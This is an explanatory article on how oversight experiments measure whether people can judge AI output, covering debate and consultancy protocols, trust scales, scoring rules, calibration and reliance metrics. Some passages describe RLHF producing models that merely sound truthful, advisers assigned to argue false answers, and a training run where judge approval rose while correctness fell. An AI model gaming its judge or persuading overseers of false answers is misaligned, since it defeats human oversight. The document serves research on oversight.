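# Confidence, agreement and accuracy as measures of whether human oversight of AI works

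## What an oversight experiment tests and what it can record

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person looks at what the system produces and decides whether to accept it. The decision may concern a single answer, as when a lawyer checks an AI summary of a case before using it. It may also feed back into the system, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their output. Oversight works only as well as the person can tell correct output from incorrect output. Researchers measure that ability in oversight experiments, where they give people AI answers to judge, vary the help those people get, and record what they decide and how sure they feel. An oversight procedure can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

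### Why people judge answers they cannot easily check

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes why checking AI output is difficult in everyday work. Workers who use generative AI hand over part of a task but remain responsible for all of it. Good and bad output have the same confident tone, with few clues about where to look harder. Someone writing a briefing usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking one has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. The burden is heavier when the AI produces work that its user could not have evaluated.

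The difficulty also affects how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and developers train the first model to earn high scores from the second. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method will produce models that sound truthful but may not be. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people, or weaker AI systems they trust more, to supervise systems that outperform them at the task. Most proposed remedies use AI to help people judge AI, so they need testing.

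### The basic experiment

In such a test, the judge must be unable to check the answer directly, but the researcher must be able to. To meet this requirement, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The AI is more capable than the non-experts who work with it but less capable than the experts, who give the non-experts no help and only evaluate the result at the end. Like anyone using a future system more capable than all humans, the non-experts have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no straightforward way to confirm that a decision is right. The experts' evaluation lets researchers find out afterwards, which they could not do with that future system. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using exam and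 reading questions whose correct answers were already known, and later experiments have mostly done the same.

That leaves four components: a judge, an AI, a protocol and an answer key.

The judge has to lack something needed to answer the question. Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that their judges had not read. Before hearing any argument, the judges were close to guessing in 91% of the debates, giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. In some experiments the judge is an AI weaker than the one it assesses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used large language models (LLMs) this way, as cheap stand-ins for human judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

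The AI has to be wrong some of the time, since otherwise a judge who accepted every answer would get a perfect score. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) picked questions on which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told their judges that the model was usually but not always correct.

An oversight experiment tests the oversight protocol, the fixed procedure through which the judge gets help. The answer key stays hidden from the judge at least until the judge gives a verdict. Bowman and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, revealed the correct answer after each question so that judges could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because a person overseeing a real system would have to recognise a reliable method without being shown the correct answers.

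In an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant reads two statements about an unfamiliar technology, one true and one false, picks one, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. The participant then reads an exchange in which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words. Afterwards the participant picks and rates confidence again, and the experimenters compare both choices with the correct answer. The first choice matters because a high score at the end could otherwise reflect what participants already knew. The 507 human participants contributed one decision each.

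### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Debate is one of three protocols that recur in this literature. In the form that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers to convince a judge. The proposal rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, so a debater's best strategy is to argue honestly. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from a story hidden from the judge. The judge asked questions, stated probabilities after each round and decided when to stop. Their strongest debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team, who stood in for more skilled future AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a looser form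 in which one AI proposes a solution and another decides for itself whether to agree or object.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, and the judge can question the adviser. Michael and colleagues devised this as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one knowledgeable source, no opponent, and deliberate dishonesty in half the sessions. Because the assigned answer is correct half the time, a judge who always accepts it will be right on 50% of questions, however much the adviser knows.

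Open consultancy lets the adviser argue for the answer it would give itself. Blind trust then works much better, because the judge becomes as accurate as the adviser. For instance, a judge who always trusts an adviser that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. Elasky and colleagues consider open consultancy the cleaner comparison for debate, because it isn't weakened by forcing the adviser to argue for false answers.

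The term has two meanings, however, as Recchia and colleagues explain. Fabien Roger, who introduced it in 2024, meant a protocol in which developers also train the adviser to argue as convincingly as possible to the judge. Kenton and colleagues used it for a version without that training. They reused their ordinary consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. An adviser trained to persuade would make this baseline a harder test for other protocols.

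### Three families of outcome

Whatever the protocol, a session can yield self-reports, a measure of agreement and a measure of accuracy. The researcher needs different information to compute each one.

Self-reports need only a questionnaire. They include trust, meaning how far the judge would rely on the AI, and confidence, meaning how likely the judge thinks it is that a particular decision is correct. A judge who has just caught the AI in a serious mistake may be very confident in the verdict but trust the AI less than before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may highly trust a system that happens to share their opinions, or may rely on a system without much trusting it because there is no alternative. People can also misjudge their own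 performance. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI had made them faster, although their completion times had risen by 19%.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's recorded answer matches the AI's. Experimenters who ask for the judge's answer before showing the AI's advice can also report the share of cases in which the judge switched. Neither figure requires knowing the correct answer, so an organisation can compute both from the logs of a system in ordinary use. Raees and Papangelis object that, for the same reason, neither figure can establish whether the judge was right to follow the advice.

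Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure accuracy. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported an agreement rate. The review included only studies with some objective measure of appropriate reliance, so the research as a whole may report accuracy less often. Knowing the correct answers also lets researchers separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. On a two-choice question, rejecting the AI's wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the error-detection rate equals the judge's accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong. With four choices, the two measures can differ because a judge can reject one wrong answer and pick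 another.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of correct decisions. Measuring it combines two of the families of measures, because it requires both self-reports and the answer key.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Researchers who test an oversight protocol may claim that judges feel better supported, that they follow the AI more, that they are right more often, or that training an AI on their verdicts makes it more truthful. Each claim needs its own evidence, though authors and readers easily move from one to the next without it.

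Self-reports show whether judges feel better supported. This matters because people may abandon a procedure that leaves them uneasy, but a comfortable judge can still be wrong. The agreement rate shows whether judges follow the AI more. Whether they should depends on how often the AI is right, and on which questions. Testing whether judges are right more often requires comparing their answers with the answer key, and even then an overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between cases. When Kenton and colleagues split the results of open consultancy by whether the adviser had chosen correctly, the AI judges were highly accurate where the adviser was right and did poorly where it was wrong.

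A judging session cannot establish that training on its verdicts makes an AI more truthful. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2024 experiments, which involved no training. Direct evidence requires training the AI and checking its own answers against a key as training proceeds. A judging session can provide preliminary evidence by recording how often judges accept wrong answers, because a judge's acceptance is the reward in training. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer is worse than failing to reward a right one, because the first pushes the AI towards flawed reasoning while the second only withholds encouragement.

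Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out such a training run on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI supplies the feedback). The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, apart from penalties for faults of form, which makes it close to an agreement rate. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising during training while the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell, so anyone watching only the judge's approval would have missed the decline. Adding a second AI that criticised each solution kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. Because the judge was an AI and the tasks had checkable answers, the experiment doesn't show how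 training on human verdicts would turn out.

### How the choice of outcome picks the winner

An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Judges get 100 two-choice questions, and the AI answers 75 of them correctly. Researchers test two protocols, A and B, on the same questions and AI answers.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 75) | 72 | 62 |
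| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 25) | 20 | 8 |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 72% |
| Agreement rate | 92% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 79% |
| Error-detection rate | 20% | 68% |

The last three rows follow from the first two. Under A the judges accept 72 + 20 = 92 of the 100 answers, so the agreement rate is 92%. They are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is 72 + 5 = 77 out of 100. They catch 5 of the 25 errors. Under B they accept 62 + 8 = 70 answers, are correct on 62 + 17 = 79 questions, and catch 17 of the 25 errors.

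Confidence is 18 percentage points higher with A and agreement is 22 points higher, so a researcher who measured only one of these would recommend A. Accuracy is 2 points higher with B, and error detection is 48 points higher. The accuracy gap is small because B's judges catch 12 more errors than A's but also wrongly reject 10 more right answers. In a real study of this size, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Whether A or B leads also depends on how often the AI is right, since a more accurate AI gives the judges fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject.

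A judge who deferred to the AI, accepting every answer unchecked, would score 75% here. Protocol A improves on that by two percentage points and B by four. Judges are overconfident under A, where they are 90% sure on average and right 77% of the time, and underconfident under B, where they are 72% sure and right 79% of the time. Proper scoring rules for confidence penalise both kinds of mismatch. For every 100 answers, a developer who trained the AI on these verdicts would reward 92 under A, 20 of them wrong, and 70 under B, 8 of them wrong. B would also leave 13 right answers unrewarded, compared with 3 under A.

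## Measuring trust and confidence

In the invented example, judges were 90% confident in their individual verdicts under protocol A and 72% confident under protocol B. If the researchers had instead asked whether the judges trusted the AI, felt able to spot its mistakes or wanted to use the protocol again, the answers might have favoured either protocol. Studies often do not clearly distinguish these four self-reports, so a reader has to check the wording of the question before accepting a study's label for what it measured.

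### Four self-reports and typical questions

Trust is about the whole system, while confidence in a decision is about a single verdict. A judge's confidence in their own ability covers a whole class of decisions, including ones they have not yet made. Preference and perceived usefulness are about the tool or protocol, usually compared with an alternative.

| Self-report | Typical item | What could check it |
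|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | "I can trust the system" | The system's reliability, but only loosely |
| Confidence in one decision | "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" | The answer key |
| Confidence in one's own ability | "How many of the next 20 answers will you judge correctly?" | The judge's accuracy on those 20 |
| Preference or usefulness | "I would like to use this tool again" | Whether the judge does use it again |

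The wording and labels of questionnaires do not always match what they measure. The most common trust scale includes the item "I am confident in the system", which measures trust despite its wording. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, asked people how comfortable they would feel using an LLM and a search engine for the same health task. They called the difference between the two ratings "relative trust", though it is closer to a preference. Their general trust score also includes statements about future behaviour, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information they supplied me".

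### Trust scales

Most published trust scores come from a scale that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues wrote in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve into one trust score.

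Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single score is justified. Each of their 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. When the chatbot was the one that failed, it said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model in which all twelve ratings reflect one attitude fitted the data poorly. A model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust fitted better, though not well on every index. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so higher trust tended to come with lower distrust, but neither score fully determined the other.

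McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two clusters but suspect the split may only reflect the negative wording of some items, and they consider the single average good enough. In an oversight experiment, separate scores seem safer, since they require no extra questions. A judge who has just watched one AI expose another's weak argument may be wary of the system and still find it dependable. The single average would put that judge in the middle of the scale, alongside someone with no opinion.

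Twelve questions are too many to repeat after every answer, so McGrath and colleagues validated a short form with three items, on whether people are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. Scores for an assistant described as having performed well and one described as having performed badly differed by 2.6 points on the short form and 1.6 on the full scale. None of the three items mentions honesty or deception, which is a drawback when an adviser may be arguing for a false answer, but short-form scores also differed when the assistant had favoured sponsored products. Researchers also commonly use single questions or scales of their own, but few test what these measure, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

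Even a well-tested scale cannot show whether judges trust the AI the right amount, because nobody knows which score out of 7 would suit a system that is right 75% of the time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of the papers it reviewed compared self-reported trust with what the system could do. The usual method is to vary the system's reliability, for instance from 60% to 90%, and see whether ratings rise and fall with it. This tests whether trust moves in the right direction. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust could still be far too low if people rate a perfect system only slightly above a nearly perfect one and give both low marks.

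### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most research on trust in AI uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the AI's answer.

Confusing trust with reliance can make findings seem to conflict when they don't. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, compares two experiments that set out to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people identify fake hotel reviews with a machine's help and counted how often they followed its prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions and gave them a questionnaire. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised trust,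 while Cheng and colleagues found no effect. Both results can be true because Lai and Tan had measured reliance rather than trust.

Trust affects reliance but does not fully determine it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. A judge with ten minutes to check twenty answers may accept most of them regardless of how much they trust the AI.

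Lee and See's definition also implies that the judge must have something to lose. A participant with nothing at stake can accept every answer, or give the AI a high rating, without trusting it in this sense. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 78% of the user studies they reviewed included some risk, most often by letting participants win or lose points.

### Making confidence testable

Confidence in a decision can be tested when the judge states it as a probability. If a judge is 80% confident in each of 50 decisions, about 40 should be correct, and if only 30 are, the judge was overconfident. A single decision cannot show overconfidence, because someone who is 80% sure expects to be wrong one time in five.

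The researcher has to ask for a probability explicitly. On a slider from 0 to 100 labelled "confidence", a person guessing between two answers might enter 0, meaning no confidence, or 50, meaning an even chance. The instructions should say that 50 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty. A five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident" can show whether judges are right more often when they feel surer. It can't show whether their confidence matches their accuracy, because "very confident" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage of correct decisions.

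Researchers then need a way to score the probabilities. Let p be the stated probability that a decision is correct, let y be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and let n be the number of decisions. Two standard scores, given in this form by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, are:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = (1/n) × Σ [−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

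The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score depends on the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693, no matter how many decisions are correct.

The invented example gave only average confidence, so suppose that every judge reported the average on every decision. Under protocol A, the 77% of decisions that are right each receive a penalty of (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, and the 23% that are wrong each receive 0.90² = 0.81. The Brier score is 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.81 = 0.194. Under protocol B, it is 0.79 × 0.0784 + 0.21 × 0.5184 = 0.171. The logarithmic scores are 0.611 for A and 0.527 for B. B does better on both measures although its judges are less confident, mainly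 because a mistake at 90% confidence carries a much larger penalty than one at 72%.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Judges who know how they will be scored might misstate their confidence to get a better score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule strictly proper if people can get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

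For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. Suppose a judge privately believes that a verdict has probability q of being correct, but reports p. The penalty the judge should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge's report affects only the (p − q)² term of the expected penalty, which is zero when the report matches the judge's belief. A judge who is 72% confident and reports 72% expects a penalty of 0.202. Reporting 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.280, and reporting 60% would raise it to 0.216.

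Other reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, without squaring it. A judge who believes 72% would expect a penalty of 0.403 for reporting 72% and 0.280 for reporting 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

Michael and colleagues scored judges in their debate experiments with a logarithmic rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Scores were therefore negative, and closer to zero was better. While setting the probabilities, judges could see on screen what they would score if either answer proved correct. The penalty for continuing made them consider whether further argument was worth it. Before penalties, a well-calibrated judge can expect a score of −0.72 when stopping at 80% and −0.61 when stopping at 85%,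 so a judge who moves from 80% to 85% over two more rounds can expect to gain 0.11 and lose 0.10.

The judges' pay did not depend on their scores. Michael and colleagues ranked them on a leaderboard by average score and asked them to maximise that average. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who are trying to maximise their average. Someone who cares about finishing first may do better to exaggerate their confidence and hope for luck, especially over a small number of debates.

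The choice between the two scores matters most when judges report probabilities near 0% or 100%. A judge who reports 100% and is wrong receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which makes the whole group's average infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that one agency's solar flare forecasts had an infinite average penalty but still had a better Brier score than a rival's. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that, under the logarithmic rule, calling a very unlikely event impossible is "an unforgivable sin". With human judges, researchers can use the Brier score or limit reports to between 1% and 99%. They should choose before seeing the data, because the two scores can rank protocols differently.

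Gneiting and Raftery write that scores can be compared directly only when they cover exactly the same cases. A protocol tested on easier questions tends to get a better Brier score even if it helps judges less.

### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier and logarithmic scores combine how often judges are right with how well they know when they are right. Expected calibration error looks only at whether stated confidence matches the share of correct decisions. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

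Expected calibration error = Σ (decisions in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

When confidence is constant, there is only one bin, so the error is 13 percentage points for protocol A and 7 for B. The error doesn't show whether judges were overconfident or underconfident, so researchers should report that separately.

The measured calibration error depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and small bins produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If judges' true accuracy at some confidence level is 80%, their observed accuracy in a bin of 50 decisions will typically be off by four or five points. Even perfectly calibrated judges would therefore show some error. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method that groups the data automatically, assuming that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises.

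Uninformative confidence reports can also have a low calibration error. A judge who reports 77% confidence in every decision and is right 77% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the reports don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. A second judge with the same accuracy and calibration gives more informative reports, with 95% confidence in 60 of 100 decisions, of which 57 are right, and 50% in the other 40, of which 20 are right.

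| | Always says 77% | Says 95% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.177 | 0.129 |
| Accuracy on the 60 most confident decisions | 77% | 95% |

The second judge has what statisticians call discrimination. An organisation could accept this judge's 60 confident verdicts and send the other 40 to an expert. With the first judge, it would not know which verdicts to send.

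The Brier score reflects the difference because it equals miscalibration minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the outcomes. The uncertainty term is q(1 − q), where q is the share of correct decisions. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when LLMs will fail, points out that this is also the score of anyone who always states q as their confidence. The judge who always says 77% scores 0 − 0 + 0.177. The second judge scores 0 − 0.049 + 0.177, which is 0.129 when calculated from unrounded parts. About half of protocol B's 0.023 lead over A comes from better calibration and about half from higher accuracy. Discrimination is zero for both protocols because confidence never varies.

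*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that calibration can be misleading on its own. Two other researchers had compared ways of adjusting image classifiers' probabilities by calibration error alone, and recommended one of them. Resin recomputed the results for seven classifiers on a set of images in 100 categories. The adjustment cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. Human judges could also have excellent calibration but poor accuracy, for example if a protocol left them 50% confident in every answer and right half the time.

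### Measuring discrimination directly

The simplest measure is the difference between average confidence on right decisions and on wrong ones. For the judge who says 95% or 50%, it is 27 percentage points. Another measure is the probability that the judge was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Psychologists call this the area under the type 2 ROC curve. It is 0.80 for the same judge and 0.50 for the judge who always says 77%.

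Both measures tend to rise when the task gets easier, which is a problem when a protocol is meant to make the task easier. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d′ to address this. It builds on d′, which signal detection theory uses to measure how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any bias towards one response. A judge who accepts right and wrong AI answers equally often has a d′ of 0. Protocol B's judges accept 83% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

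Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own decisions would need to produce the observed spread of confidence ratings over right and wrong decisions. If meta-d′ for protocol B were 0.7, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, known as the M-ratio, would be 0.5. The judges' confidence would then separate their right decisions from their wrong ones only as well as the confidence of a person with perfect insight but half their d′.

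Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition on six large datasets. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev corrupted the data by lowering confidence on some right decisions and raising it on some wrong ones. Many still depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people took the test again. The measures also need a lot of data. Corrupting 2% of decisions shifted the average measure by about one standard deviation with 400 decisions at a time, but by only a third of one with 50.

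Participants in those datasets made between 210 and 4,900 decisions each, mostly in quick laboratory tasks. A judge who reads a debate before each verdict may make a few dozen at most, and the human participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment made one. Such studies therefore can't estimate meta-d′ for individual judges. Pooling judges to get enough data creates another problem, because some people give higher confidence ratings than others whether or not they are right.

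Accuracy among high-confidence decisions, or selective accuracy, is easier to compute and explain. The researcher can set a threshold, such as 90%, and report the accuracy of decisions above it and the share of decisions that reach it. But a threshold can produce odd comparisons. When confidence is constant within each protocol, every decision under protocol A passes a 90% threshold, with 77% accuracy, and none under B does. Comparing the most confident 60% of decisions under each protocol avoids this if confidence varies enough to rank them. Researchers should fix the threshold or the share in advance, because trying several and reporting the best would make any protocol look better than it is.

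### When a self-report is the right outcome

Some questions about a protocol concern the judge's experience, such as how demanding the work feels. The usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. Researchers can't get this information from an answer key, and it bears on whether judges could tolerate the protocol for a full working day. Researchers should measure time spent with a clock, because people can misjudge it, as the software developers did in the trial that Feigh cites.

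Self-report is also a suitable way to measure willingness to use a tool, at least before the tool is available. McGrath and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Trust scores predicted these intentions very well, but participants had only read descriptions of the systems, and they answered the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend. Once a tool is available, records of who uses it are better evidence.

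Self-reports are also appropriate when a decision has no correct answer to score it against. Zhou and colleagues studied such a case in a preregistered experiment. Someone seeking health information may be deciding whether to take a problem such as loneliness to an LLM at all, and often lacks the knowledge to verify the LLM's reply.

The researchers divided 500 American adults into five groups. A baseline group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing particular risks of LLMs, in general or health-specific terms, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot and filled in the questionnaires.

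Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Confidence in deciding when to use an LLM was 3.97 and 3.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cards reduced people's preference for an LLM over a search engine for answering medical questions and coping with an impairment. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred the LLM in every group. Using only one of these questions to measure trust would have missed most of these results.

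In Zhou and colleagues' baseline group, people who scored lowest on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted LLMs most and were most confident in deciding when to use them. Confidence in one's own ability is therefore weak evidence of that ability. The researchers say their single-item confidence measure captures how sure people feel, not whether their decisions were appropriate.

They nevertheless describe the risk cards as a corrective for miscalibrated trust, partly because the cards brought less knowledgeable people's trust closer to that of more knowledgeable people. This assumes that the more knowledgeable people's level of trust was about right, which the experiment did not test. Researchers could test this for some of the tasks. For example, a doctor can check the answers to many medical questions, so a follow-up could show people a mixture of sound and faulty replies and record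 which ones they accept.

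## Measuring agreement and accuracy when the AI is sometimes wrong

A researcher who shows judges a mix of right and wrong AI answers can count the answers they accept instead of asking how confident they feel. The simplest counts include every accepted answer, right or wrong, so the researcher can't use them to tell whether a protocol helps judges check answers or merely persuades them.

### Agreement and switching

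The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, not how often judges agree with each other. In a debate where two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, there is no single AI answer to match. The researcher can then use the answer the model gives when asked directly, or leave out agreement and report accuracy.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that the same agreement rate can go with very different accuracy. An AI is right on seven of ten two-choice questions, and a judge accepts seven of its answers, for an agreement rate of 70%. The judge scores 100% if those are the seven right answers, but 40% if they are the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

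A high agreement rate doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone, either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a judge who relied on the AI and a judge who had already reached the same answer count equally. Researchers who want to measure influence therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's, and count changes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives this formula:

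Switch rate = decisions switched to the AI's answer / decisions where the judge's first answer differed from the AI's

Some researchers divide by all decisions instead, which is how Raees and Papangelis describe the measure. If a judge disagrees with the AI on 45 of 100 questions and switches to its answer on 37 of them, the switch rate is 82% of disagreements but 37% of all decisions.

When answers lie on a scale, researchers can measure how far the judge moved toward the AI's answer. The weight of advice is the change in the judge's answer divided by the distance between the judge's first answer and the AI's. If a judge first gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, sees that the AI gives it 80%, and moves to 50%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25.

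The switch rate and the weight of advice measure the AI's influence on people, which can be good or bad. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, the machine was right 87% of the time and people working alone only 51%, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) note in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Every form of help that Lai and Tan tested raised people's accuracy, but it also made them accept the machine's answer more often whether or not it was correct. With a gap that wide, anything that made people follow the machine more often would have raised their accuracy, including a bare instruction to follow it.

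### Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right

With an answer key, the researcher can count acceptances separately for right and wrong AI answers:

Over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted / all wrong AI answers

Error-detection rate = wrong AI answers rejected / all wrong AI answers

Under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers

The error-detection rate and the over-reliance rate always add up to 100%. In the invented example, the error-detection rate was 20% under protocol A and 68% under B, so the over-reliance rates were 80% and 32%. The under-reliance rate was 4% under A (3 of 75 right answers) and 17% under B (13 of 75).

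Readers should check the denominators here too. Schoeffer and colleagues express wrong acceptances as a share of all decisions. By that measure, protocol A's rate would be 20% instead of 80%. A third option is to express them as a share of accepted answers, which gives 22% under A (20 of 92) and 11% under B (8 of 70). That share matters most to people who use the approved output.

Many papers report only totals, but for two-choice questions a reader can often work out how often judges agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. This requires only the overall agreement rate, the judges' accuracy and the AI's accuracy.

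Right AI answers accepted = (agreement + judges' accuracy + AI accuracy − 100) / 2

For protocol A this is (92 + 77 + 75 − 100) / 2 = 72, as it should be, and subtraction gives the other three counts. Schoeffer and colleagues used the same relationships to re-examine Liu and colleagues' experiment on explanations. In one condition people followed the AI in 85.9% of decisions and were right in 61.5%, while the AI was right in about 67.4%. They therefore accepted about 85% of the AI's right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, which means they could not tell when it was wrong.

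An aid can push people in this direction even when its designers intend the opposite. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined evidence from photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the advice more, but people who saw the two assessments agree followed the advice more often. Seeing them conflict did not change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected the display to help most in those cases. They point out that team accuracy alone can't reveal this kind of failure, because accuracy also rises when people adopt more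 advice from an AI that is usually right.

### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

The split doesn't show why a judge accepted a wrong answer. The AI may have persuaded the judge to abandon a correct view, or the judge may have already held the same wrong view. To distinguish these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted a design from psychological research on advice. The judge answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design of this kind.

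Each decision then has a first answer, an AI answer and a final answer, each right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table lists them with Schemmer and colleagues' labels. The last two columns extend the invented example and assume that the judges' first answers were right on 60 of the 100 questions.

| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | Label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
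| Right | Right | Right | None | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 5 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 27 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 10 | 6 |

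Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from the four labelled rows:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

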